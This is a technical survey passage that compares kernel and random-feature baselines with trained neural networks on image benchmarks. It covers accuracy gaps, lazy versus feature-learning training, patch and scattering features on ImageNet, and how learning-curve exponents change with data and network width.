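| Augmentation | Kernel | Network | Gap in points | Kernel errors per network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 91.2% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Flips | 89.8% | 93.4% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Extensive | 91.2% | 96.0% | 4.8 | 2.2 |

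The kernel misclassifies 880 of the 10,000 test images and the network 400, so a gap of 4.8 percentage points means that the kernel makes 2.2 times as many errors. Differences in percentage points are misleading when accuracy is near 100%, because neither model has much room left to improve. The relative difference also grows with augmentation, which removes more than half of the network's errors but only a quarter of the kernel's.

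Results on CIFAR-10.1, a harder test set of 2,000 newer images from the same ten classes, support the use of ratios. The kernel with extensive augmentation scored 79.4% and the network 89.8%. The gap more than doubles, to 10.4 points, but the kernel's error is 2.0 times the network's, close to the ratio on the original test set. With flips alone, the ratio is 1.4, compared with 1.5 on CIFAR-10. If tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set had inflated the kernel's accuracy much, the kernel should have done relatively worse on the new images, but it did not.

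It is uncertain how much of the remaining gap comes from learned features. Adlam and colleagues say that nobody knows how much data augmentation can explain the difference between networks and kernels, and the kernel's accuracy was still rising at twenty copies per image. The network's 96.0% from 2020 is not a ceiling for trained networks, because the network was deliberately plain, without batch normalisation or the shortcut connections of residual networks. Deep kernel machines have reached 94.5%, but they use the labels to adapt their kernels, so they are not fixed-feature baselines.

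### When learned features reduce accuracy

Fully connected networks on images provide the clearest cases in which lazy training wins. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, compared the two kinds of training within a single network instead of comparing a network with a separate kernel. They trained

$$F(x) = \alpha\,\big[f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0)\big],$$

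and varied the scale $\alpha$ over eleven orders of magnitude. Training is lazy when $\alpha$ is large, and the features change when it is small. The boundary lies where $\alpha\sqrt h$ is of order 1, with $h$ for the width of the network.

Geiger and colleagues used 10,000 training images from each dataset and merged the classes into two groups. Fully connected networks did better with lazy training than with feature learning on MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST (handwritten letters), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. A four-layer convolutional network with average pooling did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, and on Fashion-MNIST it did best at an intermediate scale. For the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, lazy training stayed ahead even after they averaged the predictions of 20 networks, so variance between random starts cannot explain its lead.

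This result seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' ensembles, where the fully connected network and its kernel tied. The scale may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues' plain fully connected network has $\alpha=1$ and $h=2{,}048$ in the NTK parameterisation, so $\alpha\sqrt h$ is about 45, well inside the lazy regime. Its features probably changed too little to help or hurt performance much. Arora and colleagues' convolutional networks have 1,024 channels and a multiplier of 0.05, which gives a value of 1.6, close to the boundary. The boundary varies with architecture and data, so this is only a rough guide.

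Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues confirmed in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) that feature learning hurts fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and proposed an explanation. When a network with one hidden layer learns features, its neurons gather in a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples. The fitted function bends sharply wherever one of these ReLU neurons switches on. If the true function is smooth in all directions, these bends are errors. A lazy network's neurons stay spread out, so it produces a smoother function.

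They worked out the consequences for random target functions on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The number $\nu_t$ describes how smooth the target is. The test error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number of examples $n$, where

$$\beta_{\text{lazy}} = \min\Big\{2+\frac{4\nu}{d-1},\;\frac{2\nu_t}{d-1}\Big\}, \qquad \beta_{\text{feature}} = \min\Big\{1+\frac{3}{d-1},\;\frac{2\nu_t}{d-1}\Big\},$$

and $\nu$ is $1/2$ for the NTK and $3/2$ for the NNGP kernel. If the target is rough, the term with $\nu_t$ is the smaller one in both formulas and the two methods improve at the same rate. If it is very smooth, lazy training improves faster. In five dimensions, the exponents are then 2.5 for the NTK and 1.75 for feature learning, so ten times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of about 316 for the NTK and 56 for the network that learns features. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations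 with a constant target in two, three and five dimensions agreed with it.

The formula may also explain why the NNGP kernel often beats the NTK. The NNGP kernel produces smoother functions, which may suit images better. This smoothness gives it an exponent of 3.5 for a very smooth target in five dimensions.

Petrini and colleagues looked for directions in which an image classifier should be smooth. They chose small deformations that move each pixel by about one position and leave the object recognisable. They then divided the change in the network's output under such a deformation by the change under random noise of the same size. This ratio was consistently lower for lazy training on all three datasets, so the lazy networks were less sensitive to deformations relative to noise.

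The measurement fits their explanation but does not prove that extra sensitivity causes the extra errors. Feature learning also helped the same networks by making them less sensitive to uninformative pixels at the edges of the images, but it still lowered accuracy overall. In convolutional networks, training instead tends to make the output more stable under deformations, which Petrini and colleagues say remains unexplained. The theorems about hidden directions mostly describe fully connected networks, the ones in which feature learning does not improve accuracy on images.

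### Small datasets and other kinds of data

Kernels also have a reputation for doing well when data are scarce. Arora and co-workers found that the NTK beat Gaussian kernels, random forests and other standard methods on 90 tabular datasets with at most 5,000 examples each. Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison between the NTK and the Gaussian kernel, but tuned each over four validation splits instead of one. The average accuracy was 83.2% for the NTK and 83.4% for the Gaussian kernel. On these datasets, a kernel derived from a neural network offers no advantage over one that depends only on the distance between inputs.

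On small subsets of CIFAR-10, Shankar and colleagues found that the network did much worse than both the NTK and their own kernel until they added batch normalisation, and then it beat both. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset, which has only 500 training images per class, the kernel scored 65.3% without augmentation and the matching network 64.7%, but batch normalisation raised the network to 70.3%. They suspect that the original networks had trouble training. If so, the kernel's apparent advantage came from a reliable solver, and a network with better optimisation could still benefit from learned features.

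Tiny ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes and four times as many pixels per image. Adlam and colleagues reached 44.7% accuracy with their pooled convolutional kernel. They cite published results without augmentation of 43.1% for ResNet-18, a standard residual network, and 45.4% for ConvMixer-16, a newer convolutional design. The kernel is competitive with both, but neither network shares its architecture, so the comparison does not measure a feature-learning gap. The comparison also omits augmentation, which helped networks more than kernels on CIFAR-10.

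Outside images, the same team found cases in which a kernel beat the best published result. They used kernels from one-dimensional convolutional networks to predict how well mutated versions of a viral protein would function. The kernel did better than the best earlier method on three of the six ways of splitting the data and worse on the other three. On one split, the rank correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method. On a dataset of about 400,000 small molecules, a kernel derived from a graph neural network, which processes a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, had an average precision of 0.265. Comparable trained networks scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best published model scored 0.301.

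## Random patches, wavelets and untrained networks as baselines up to ImageNet

Kernels matched to a network become impractical on larger datasets. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so it has 576 times as many pairs of images as CIFAR-10. At the usual resolution, each pair also takes 2,401 times as much computation. The Myrtle kernel, which takes about 300 GPU hours on CIFAR-10, would therefore take about 400 million GPU hours on ImageNet. An alternative is to compute features explicitly and fit a linear readout to them by gradient descent. This avoids computing a similarity for every pair of images, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of images.

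Most of these baselines differ in architecture from the trained networks they are compared with, so the gap in accuracy reflects both architecture and learned features.

### Describing an image by its patches

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, set out the procedure that later patch baselines follow:

1. Cut small squares, usually 6 × 6 pixels, from random places in the training images. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 108 numbers.
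2. Even out each patch's brightness and contrast, then whiten the patches.
3. Build a dictionary of $K$ typical patches with k-means clustering, which groups similar patches and keeps the average of each group.
4. Compare the patch at every position in an image with the dictionary, and encode the result as $K$ numbers.
5. Add up the codes within each quarter of the image, which gives $4K$ features.
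6. Fit a linear classifier to these features.

Only the last step uses labels. On CIFAR-10, the simplest code, which is 1 for the nearest dictionary entry and 0 for all the others, gave 68.6% accuracy with 1,600 entries. A softer code sets feature $k$ to $\max(0, \mu - z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the distance to entry $k$ and $\mu$ is the average distance to all entries, so about half the features are nonzero. It gave 77.9% with 1,600 entries and 79.6% with 4,000, the best published result on CIFAR-10 at the time. The same code with 64 entries gets 62.3%, according to a comparison in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014).

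Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, then tested how much the clustering contributes. They paired nine dictionaries with several encodings and measured accuracy by cross-validation on the training set. With an encoding that keeps similarities above a threshold, a dictionary of random noise scored 73.2%, patches copied from the images scored 78.1%, and the best learned dictionary scored 79.4%. With an encoding that keeps only the best match, the three figures fell to 65.8%, 70.1% and 71.4%. The encoding matters a lot and real image content helps, but learning a dictionary adds only 1.3 points over sampling patches.

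With sampled patches, the procedure is a random feature model that draws its features from the images. Benjamin Recht and co-workers later reached 85.6% accuracy using 256,000 random patches, along with mirror images.

Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, needed far fewer. They sample a dictionary $\mathcal D$ and add the negative of every patch, so that a pattern and its inverse both have an entry. For the patch $p_i$ at position $i$ of an image, they set

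$$\phi_{d,i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|W(p_i - d)\| \le \tau_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad W = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the patches, $W$ whitens them, and the cut-off $\tau_i$ lets through a number of neighbours equal to 40% of the dictionary size. They then average $\phi$ over small overlapping regions and fit a linear readout, using random flips and crops of the training images. The accuracy is 85.6% with 10,000 patches and 86.7% with 60,000. Replacing the zeros and ones with a smooth function of distance brings it to 86.9%.

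This model and the one that gave 68.6% in 2011 both use a crude code, in which each feature is 0 or 1. But this model marks thousands of a patch's near neighbours, which describes the patch much more precisely than marking only the nearest one, as the 2011 model did.

This model is also a neural network with one hidden layer. Expanding the square gives

$$\|W(p-d)\|^2 = \|Wp\|^2 - 2\,p\cdot W^\top W d + \|Wd\|^2$$

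for patches with the mean already subtracted. The first term is the same for every dictionary entry and does not affect which entries are nearest. The rest is a convolution with the filter $W^\top W d$ plus a constant. One can therefore train the filters too and measure a feature-learning gap within a single architecture. Thiry and colleagues did so with 2,048 patches, and the accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. *SimNets* (2014) describes the same outcome for k-means dictionaries with the softer code of Coates and colleagues. Updating the dictionary with labels did not even raise the training accuracy, which suggests that gradient descent started at a local minimum that it could not leave. The absence of a gap here does not rule out better filters, since training may simply have failed to find them.

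### Wavelets and untrained networks

*Wavelet scattering* uses hand-designed filters called wavelets, which are short wave patterns of different sizes and orientations. It convolves the image with them, takes absolute values, repeats both operations on the result, and averages over neighbourhoods. The averages change little when the image shifts slightly or deforms. A version by Edouard Oyallon and Stéphane Mallat reached 82.2% on CIFAR-10 in 2015 without taking any patches from the data. However, the choice of wavelets reflects knowledge that edges at different scales matter in images.

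Another option is to fit a readout to the outputs of untrained networks. Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, initialise a network at random, record its single output for every image, and use that number as one feature. They then initialise the network again for the next feature. As the number of features grows, their inner product approaches the average

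$$k(x,x') = \mathbb E_\theta\big[f(x;\theta)\,f(x';\theta)\big],$$

which for a network with one hidden layer and a random Gaussian readout is exactly the NNGP kernel, whatever the width.

With 3,072 untrained features, the same as the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, every architecture Amid and colleagues tried beat a linear classifier on the pixels. A small network with two convolutional layers did best, and larger residual networks did worse. The architectures ranked in roughly the same order after training without data augmentation, so untrained features might be a quick way to compare them. However, with a different initialisation and activation function, removing a residual network's shortcut connections improved the trained network but made the untrained features worse.

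Daniely, Frostig and colleagues (*Random Features for Compositional Kernels*, 2017) draw random features for kernels modelled on convolutional networks without running any network. Suppose a layer turns the similarity $\rho$ from the layer below into $\sum_i a_i\rho^i$, where the $a_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. To draw a feature for this layer, they pick a degree $i$ with probability $a_i$ and multiply $i$ independent features of the layer below. The inner product of two inputs' features then equals the layer's kernel on average. Repeating this for every layer gives a feature that is a product of a few simple functions of the pixels, which is fast to compute.

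They prove that if no feature is larger than 1, a number of features proportional to the number of training examples gives the same error guarantee as the exact kernel, up to a constant factor. That suggests about a million features for ImageNet. More are needed if the basic features are larger than 1. Under the ordinary inner product, features for a unit vector with three coordinates, such as a rescaled colour pixel, must reach a size of at least $\sqrt{1.5}$. A product of ten of them can therefore reach 7.6, which multiplies the number of features the theorem requires for a given kernel accuracy by about 3,300. These are worst-case bounds, but they make it likely that results from a few thousand random features understate what an untrained architecture can do.

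### The gap on ImageNet

ImageNet results are reported as *top-1* accuracy, the share of images for which the model's most likely class is correct, and *top-5* accuracy, the share for which the correct class is among its five most likely. Random guessing scores 0.1% top-1. The first six rows of this table are linear readouts on features not trained with labels.

| Features | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
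| Raw pixels | 3.4% | – |
| Outputs of 31,568 untrained ResNet-18s | 12.2% | – |
| Untrained AlexNet | 18.3% | – |
| AlexNet with filters set from unlabelled images | 24.5% | – |
| Wavelet scattering | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| 2,048 random patches | 36.0% | 57.6% |
| Wavelet scattering with a dictionary trained on labels | 51.6% | 73.7% |
| Trained AlexNet (2012 design) | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| Trained ResNet-152 (2015 design) | – | 94.1% |

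AlexNet is the convolutional network that made such networks popular after its success on ImageNet in 2012. The figure for its untrained version comes from a table in Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), *Look, Listen and Learn*. (Thiry and colleagues cite the same paper for a figure of 18.9%.) AlexNet trained from scratch reached 51.0% in that comparison, almost 33 points higher. Arandjelović and Zisserman's own deeper network scored 12.9% untrained and 59.2% trained, a difference of 46 points. The deeper network was worse than AlexNet before training but better after it, so the ranking by untrained features that Amid and colleagues saw on small images does not hold for this pair.

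The patch baseline trails trained networks by more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. By 2022 the best networks had passed 90% top-1 on ImageNet, with the help of pretraining on much larger image collections. The patch baseline is 54 points behind them and makes over six times as many errors. On CIFAR-10 it is 9 points behind the 96.0% network of Shankar and colleagues and makes 3.3 times as many errors. AlexNet, an older design, leads the patches by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, where it scores 89.1%, and by more than 20 on ImageNet.

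Some of this difference comes from an undersized baseline. Thiry and colleagues had limited computing resources and used only 2,048 patches on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, going from 2,048 patches to 60,000 raised accuracy from 82.5% to 86.7%. They also shrank the ImageNet images to 64 × 64 pixels, or 128 × 128 for the best result, instead of the usual 224 × 224. Doubling the resolution and the patch size together added almost 3 points. Neither more patches nor higher resolution seems likely to close a gap of 20 points, let alone 54, but nobody can be sure without running the larger model.

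Learned descriptions of small patches probably account for a good part of the gap between the patch baseline and trained networks. BagNet, a 50-layer network trained with labels, reached 70.0% top-5 even though each of its final features depends on only 9 × 9 pixels of a full-size photograph. That is 12 points better than the patch baseline, whose 12-pixel patches correspond to about 21 pixels at full size. BagNet had the advantage of finer detail, but each feature covered less of the image, which suggests that small patch size isn't what holds the baseline back. Depth also matters. Trained networks with only one or two hidden layers, which Thiry and colleagues quote for comparison, scored 26% and 44% top-5, below the fixed patches.

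Scattering gives a more direct measure of what labels can add. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, inserted one learned dictionary between the wavelets and the readout. For the scattering coefficients $\beta$ at each position, the model finds nonnegative weights $\alpha$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\|D\alpha - \beta\|^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1 ,$$

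so that a few of the 2,048 columns of $D$ add up to roughly $\beta$. They trained $D$, $\lambda$ and a linear map that compresses the coefficients together with the readout. Top-1 accuracy rose from 26.1% to 51.6%, most of the way to AlexNet. Only about 4% of the weights in $\alpha$ were nonzero, and the approximation $D\alpha$ discarded about half of $\beta$'s size. The discarded half seems to have been mostly variation between images of the same class, since a classifier with two hidden layers did much better on $D\alpha$ than on the original coefficients.

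An earlier hybrid leads to a similar conclusion. Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017), in *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, put a small trained encoder on top of scattering and, using a readout with hidden layers, reached 57.0% top-1 accuracy, about the same as AlexNet. Zarka and colleagues got 42.0% from the same kind of readout without an encoder. Both experiments add new nonlinear layers and train them, so training may account for only part of the improvement. Still, a dictionary trained on labels nearly doubled accuracy on ImageNet, while training the patch dictionary on CIFAR-10 did not improve accuracy.

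An untrained network can be a much stronger baseline outside images. Arandjelović and Zisserman also fitted linear classifiers to sound features from their network. On a test with ten kinds of acoustic scene, such as a bus or a park, the untrained features scored 85% and the trained ones 93%. On a test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, the untrained features scored 62.5% and the trained ones 79.3%.

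### How much the best kernels owe to image statistics

Thiry and colleagues call a kernel *data-independent* if its features do not depend on the training images, as with a randomly initialised network, and *data-driven* if they do. Their main argument is that the most accurate kernels on CIFAR-10, which other researchers had described as fixed, were all data-driven, because each involved a step that extracted patches or whitened the images.

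In *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a kernel whose accuracy comes from two separate improvements, only one of which uses the images. The other is a better kind of pooling. They prove that, if images wrap around at the borders, global average pooling has exactly the same effect as training the unpooled kernel on every possible shift of every image. For CIFAR-10, the pooled kernel therefore gives the same predictions as the unpooled kernel trained on 51.2 million shifted images, but needs a matrix for only the 50,000 originals.

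Many of these shifts are unrealistic because they cut an object in half and put the pieces at opposite edges. Li and colleagues therefore average only over shifts of up to $c$ pixels in each direction. For the NNGP kernel, the best accuracy over four depths was 66.8% without pooling, 78.5% with global average pooling and 80.8% with $c=16$. Adding mirror images raised the last figure to 82.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes are already centred, the best setting was only $c=4$.

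The improvement that does use the images is a layer of 2,048 random patches, 5 × 5 pixels each and whitened, through which every image passes before the kernel sees it. This raised the accuracy from 82.2% to 88.9%, the result for which the kernel is known. (Li and colleagues chose the depth and $c$ by test accuracy, but neighbouring settings scored within a few tenths of a point.)

Thiry and colleagues collected similar comparisons for other kernels and added one of their own, in which they replaced the patches in their dictionary with Gaussian noise.

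| Kernel | Data-independent | Data-driven | Difference in points | What it takes from the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiry and colleagues, 60,000 patches | 78.6% | 86.7% | 8.1 | Patches |
| Shankar and colleagues, 5 layers | 77.7% | 85.8% | 8.1 | Whitening |
| Li and colleagues | 82.2% | 88.9% | 6.7 | Patches |
| Convolutional kernel network, 2 layers | 81.1% | 86.2% | 5.1 | Patches |

The convolutional kernel network in the last row, a method by Julien Mairal, approximates a kernel layer by layer. The gains of 5 to 8 points are larger than many of the gaps between kernels and trained networks on this dataset.

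The gain probably arises because real patches occupy only a small part of the space of possible patches. Thiry and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the patches fill from how quickly the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour grows with $k$. In high dimensions, this distance hardly grows because the neighbours are all about equally far away. Even after whitening, the estimate was about 10% of the full dimension, or roughly 11 of the 108 dimensions of a 6 × 6 colour patch. Dictionary entries sampled from images lie in the region that real patches occupy, where they can separate one kind of edge or texture from another. Noise entries are spread over all 108 dimensions, and most are far from any real patch.

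The patches can come from a different dataset than the one being classified. When Thiry and colleagues filled the CIFAR-10 dictionary with patches from ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points from 82.5%. The dictionary therefore contributes general information about photographs and little specific to CIFAR-10. One could compile it once and reuse it on other photographs, like a set of wavelets.

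Ready-made patches seem to help less when the network is trained. *Pre-Warm* (2026) tests dictionaries as starting values for a network's first layer, which training then adjusts. Copies of random patches never significantly improved accuracy on colour images, but filters from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which patches vary most, did help on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A trained network can presumably learn filters suited to photographs, while a frozen layer has to start with them.

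### Whether unlabelled images count as training

Researchers disagree on what to call these features. Coates and colleagues call their k-means step unsupervised feature learning, while Thiry and colleagues call their patch model a baseline without representation learning. But k-means centroids and randomly sampled patches performed almost equally well in Coates and Ng's tests, so the different names do not reflect a difference in how useful the features are.

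One convention is to count everything that does not use labels as part of the baseline. This fits the theory, since the counting argument for parities applies to kernels that depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. The gap between the baseline and the trained network then measures what the network learned from labels. But this convention also includes networks whose layers were all trained by gradient descent. Arandjelović and Zisserman trained one such network without labels to predict whether a video frame and a sound clip belonged together, and a linear readout on its frozen image features reached 32.3% on ImageNet. Few people would call this network a fixed-feature baseline, even though it scores lower than random patches.

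The other obvious convention is to exclude any features that an optimiser has adjusted to the data. This keeps sampled patches and whitening in the baseline but excludes k-means and self-supervised networks. It is closer to how people use the word "training", but it is a poor guide to accuracy. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) trains several layers without labels for 300 passes through the data, using rules that update each connection based only on local activity. A linear readout of the resulting features reaches 80.1% on CIFAR-10, almost 7 points less than Thiry and colleagues reached with sampled patches.

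A network described as untrained may still have used data. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using averages that the network collects from images. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) compares networks with human brain scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. It distinguishes an untrained network that keeps the default averages from one that has collected them from 50 batches of unlabelled CIFAR-10 images without changing its weights. In this comparison, the choice of averages determines whether the untrained network beats the trained ones.

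Using unlabelled image statistics in a baseline narrows its gap to a trained network, but how much depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the kernel of Li and colleagues trails the 93.4% network of Shankar and colleagues, which also used mirror images, by 11.2 points without patches and 4.5 points with them, so these statistics remove 60% of the gap. On ImageNet, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2015), in *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, set AlexNet's filters from unlabelled images, using methods such as k-means. This raised the linear readout from 18.3% to 24.5%, against 51.0% for the trained network, which removed only about a fifth of the gap. An image's nearest neighbours under such features shared its texture and shape but often showed a different kind of object. Such features may be enough to separate CIFAR-10's ten classes but not ImageNet's, which include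 more than a hundred breeds of dog.

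## How the gap changes with the amount of data and the width of the network

Most of the accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10 come from a single training-set size, usually 50,000 images. With more images or fewer, the same network and kernel can be further apart, closer together or in the opposite order. A *learning curve*, which plots test error against the number of training examples $n$, shows which of these happens. For many models it is close to a power law,

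$$\mathcal E(n) \approx A\,n^{-\beta},$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The number $\beta$ is the *data-scaling exponent*. Halving the error takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much data, wherever on the curve one starts.

Two models can differ in $A$, in $\beta$ or in both. If training the features has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by a fixed factor, such as three, the network has a lower $A$ than its kernel and the same $\beta$. If the network has a larger $\beta$, that factor grows with the dataset.

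### Dogs against horses

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured the exponents of a convolutional network and its two tangent kernels. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, whose synthetic images allow much larger training sets than CIFAR-10. Using only two classes kept the kernel computations feasible. The network had four convolutional layers, with 64 channels in the first, and global average pooling.

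All three models used the NTK parameterisation, squared error, and the same optimiser and settings, so that they would coincide at infinite width. The learning rate was low enough for the linear models to converge, and training stopped for each model where its test error was lowest. Solving the kernel equations directly with the best penalty gave worse test results, so unfinished training does not explain the kernels' errors.

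They repeated the comparison on SVHN with a five-layer convolutional network, which had to decide whether a house-number digit was odd or even.

| Model | Exponent, dogs and horses | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times | 0.28 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times | 0.22 |
| Empirical NTK at the start | 0.185 | 42 times | 0.19 |

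The multiples in the third column assume a pure power law. Vyas and colleagues instead fitted $A(1/n+c)^\beta$, where the constant $c$ makes the curve level off at a minimum error. The network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000, a factor of 3.7. A pure power law with exponent 0.307 would give a factor of 4.4. Over this range, halving the error took about 13 times as much data on average. The multiples of 10, 26 and 42 are therefore accurate only when the error is well above its minimum.

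### What a difference in exponents does to the gap

Suppose a network and a kernel both have 10% error at 1,000 examples, and their errors then follow pure power laws with exponents of 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the kernel.

| Training examples | Network error | Kernel error | Gap in points | Kernel errors per network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.3% | 16.3% | −4.0 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 | 1.0 |
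| 10,000 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 million | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Testing only at 100 examples would suggest that training the features hurts, and testing only at 1,000 that it makes no difference. The gap in percentage points rises and then shrinks, while the ratio of errors keeps growing. The real curves also changed order in one of the two tasks, dogs and horses, where the network beat the infinite-width NTK only on larger training sets. On SVHN, the network was ahead even on small training sets.

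The ratio grows slowly, and doubling it takes about 1,600 times as much data. The difference looks larger when measured in examples. In this illustration, the kernel needs about 28,000 examples to match the network's error with 10,000, and about 760,000 to match its error with 100,000.

Vyas and colleagues argue that exponents are a better basis for comparison than accuracy at one size, partly because they depend less on the choice of hyperparameters. They tested this by changing how they trained the network on dogs and horses:

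| Change to the network's training | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Learning rate three times higher | 0.333 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No change | 0.307 |
| All the data in every step | 0.294 |
| Training to convergence, with 512 channels | 0.292 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate a thousand times lower | 0.204 |

The infinite-width kernel's exponent is 0.213, or 0.219 with training to convergence. The network's exponent is better in every row but the last, where it falls slightly below the kernel's. Nobody trains at such a low learning rate in practice, but the result shows that a finite network with trainable features does not automatically have a better exponent than its kernel. On these images, it needed a reasonably large learning rate to get one.

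With very small steps, training approximates *gradient flow*, the limit in which the weights move continuously. Vyas and colleagues could not tell whether training on the images had reached that limit, but it had on an artificial task. Each input in that task had 30 noisy coordinates, and the label was the product of the signs underlying two of them, as in the XOR example. The network beat both kernels even at the smallest learning rates, and did better still at larger ones. Step size therefore explains only part of the network's advantage on that task.

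They also tried a closer approximation than the linearised network, one that keeps the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion around the starting weights. Its errors still fell more slowly than the trained network's. A theory that allows the tangent kernel to change but keeps these higher-order terms fixed would therefore miss some of what the trained network gains.

### Why a wider network can be worse

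Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279 on dogs and horses, so a 64-fold change in width made almost no difference to the exponent. But in this parameterisation, a network with a fixed training set must eventually behave like its kernel as it gets wider, so any advantage over the kernel must eventually disappear.

Vyas and colleagues looked for this decline by fixing the training set at 4,000 images and widening the network. The empirical NTK's error fell steadily toward that of the infinite-width kernel. The trained network's error fell at first, then rose toward the infinite-width kernel's error from below. On SVHN they used only 1,000 images, which let them widen the network to 4,096 channels, and the decline was stronger.

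Lee and colleagues found that extra width usually helps. They tested fully connected networks and convolutional networks with and without pooling on CIFAR-10, each in the standard and NTK parameterisations. Wider networks did better in every case except the unpooled convolutional network in the NTK parameterisation, which did best at an intermediate width. All the networks had more than enough parameters to fit their training data, so this was not *double descent*, in which error peaks when a model has barely enough parameters and then falls again as more are added.

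The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement. A network behaves like its kernel when its width is large compared with the number of examples, so accuracy should start to decline at a smaller width with 4,000 images than with all of CIFAR-10. The pooled network of Lee and colleagues scored 80.6% in the NTK parameterisation and its kernel scored 77.0%, so widening the network enough should eventually lower its accuracy too. The fully connected network is less accurate than its kernel, so its accuracy can keep rising as it widens.

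### Randomness and feature learning at finite width

Widening a network in the NTK parameterisation reduces the random variation between networks with different starting weights, which lowers the error, but it also makes the features change less, which can raise the error. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, separated these effects by varying the width $m$ and the output scale $\alpha$ independently. A small $\alpha$ makes the features change more, as in the experiments of Geiger and colleagues.

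The target was a polynomial that depended on only one hidden direction of a ten-dimensional input. For each setting, 400 ReLU networks were trained, one for every combination of 20 training sets and 20 random initializations. The predictions could then be averaged over the initializations to measure how much this reduced the error.

Lazy networks always did worse than the infinite-width NTK, but averaging the predictions of 20 of them brought the error close to the kernel's. Networks that learned features did better than the kernel over an intermediate range of training-set sizes. With more data they did worse than the kernel, because by then most of their error came from random initialization.

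The training-set size $n$ at which random starting weights account for half the error grew roughly as $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the network's width. On this task the infinite-width kernel's squared error falls as $n^{-2}$, while the variance from the starting weights is of order $1/m$ and does not vanish as $n$ grows. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when $n$ is about $\sqrt m$, which is 32 for a width of 1,000. For a kernel whose error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, they are equal when $n\approx m^{1/\beta}$, which is a million examples for $\beta=0.5$ and the same width. On hard tasks with small $\beta$, a network of ordinary width can therefore train on many more examples before the variance from its starting weights limits its accuracy.

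Feature learning delays this limit. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that when the output scale is small, the kernel grows mainly in the direction of the training labels, which are the same for every random start, so less of the initial randomness remains. They also trained residual networks to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, using 512 to 32,768 images. Networks that learned features had lower error than lazy ones at every training set size, and averaging helped the lazy ones more.

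This account may explain why the empirical NTK had a lower exponent than the infinite-width NTK on dogs and horses. The random initialization of a single finite network adds an error to its kernel's predictions that more data cannot remove, which flattens the learning curve. If this explanation is right, part of the gap between the network's exponent of 0.307 and the empirical NTK's 0.185 comes from noise in the baseline, and the infinite-width NTK's 0.213 is the fairer comparison.

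### Fixed kernels on millions of images

Fixed kernels, like trained networks, can have power-law learning curves. Adlam and colleagues fitted three infinite-width kernels to between ten and several million CIFAR-5m images. From about a hundred images upwards, the errors followed power laws over four to five orders of magnitude in dataset size. The exponent was smallest for the fully connected kernel, larger for the convolutional kernel without pooling, and largest for the pooled Myrtle kernel. On Tiny ImageNet, the Myrtle kernel's exponent was also larger at higher image resolution.

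A steeper curve is therefore not enough to show that a model learned features, since a better architecture can steepen the curve while its features stay fixed. Vyas and colleagues compared each network only with its own kernels, so a difference in architecture cannot explain the difference between their exponents. (The two sets of exponents are not directly comparable, since Adlam and colleagues measured squared error and Vyas and colleagues counted wrong classes.)

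The exponent also depends on the test images. It was largest on held-out images from CIFAR-5m, smaller on CIFAR-10 and smallest on CIFAR-10.1, which differs most from the training data. Training on more synthetic images improved the kernels' performance on real images, but less than on other synthetic images.

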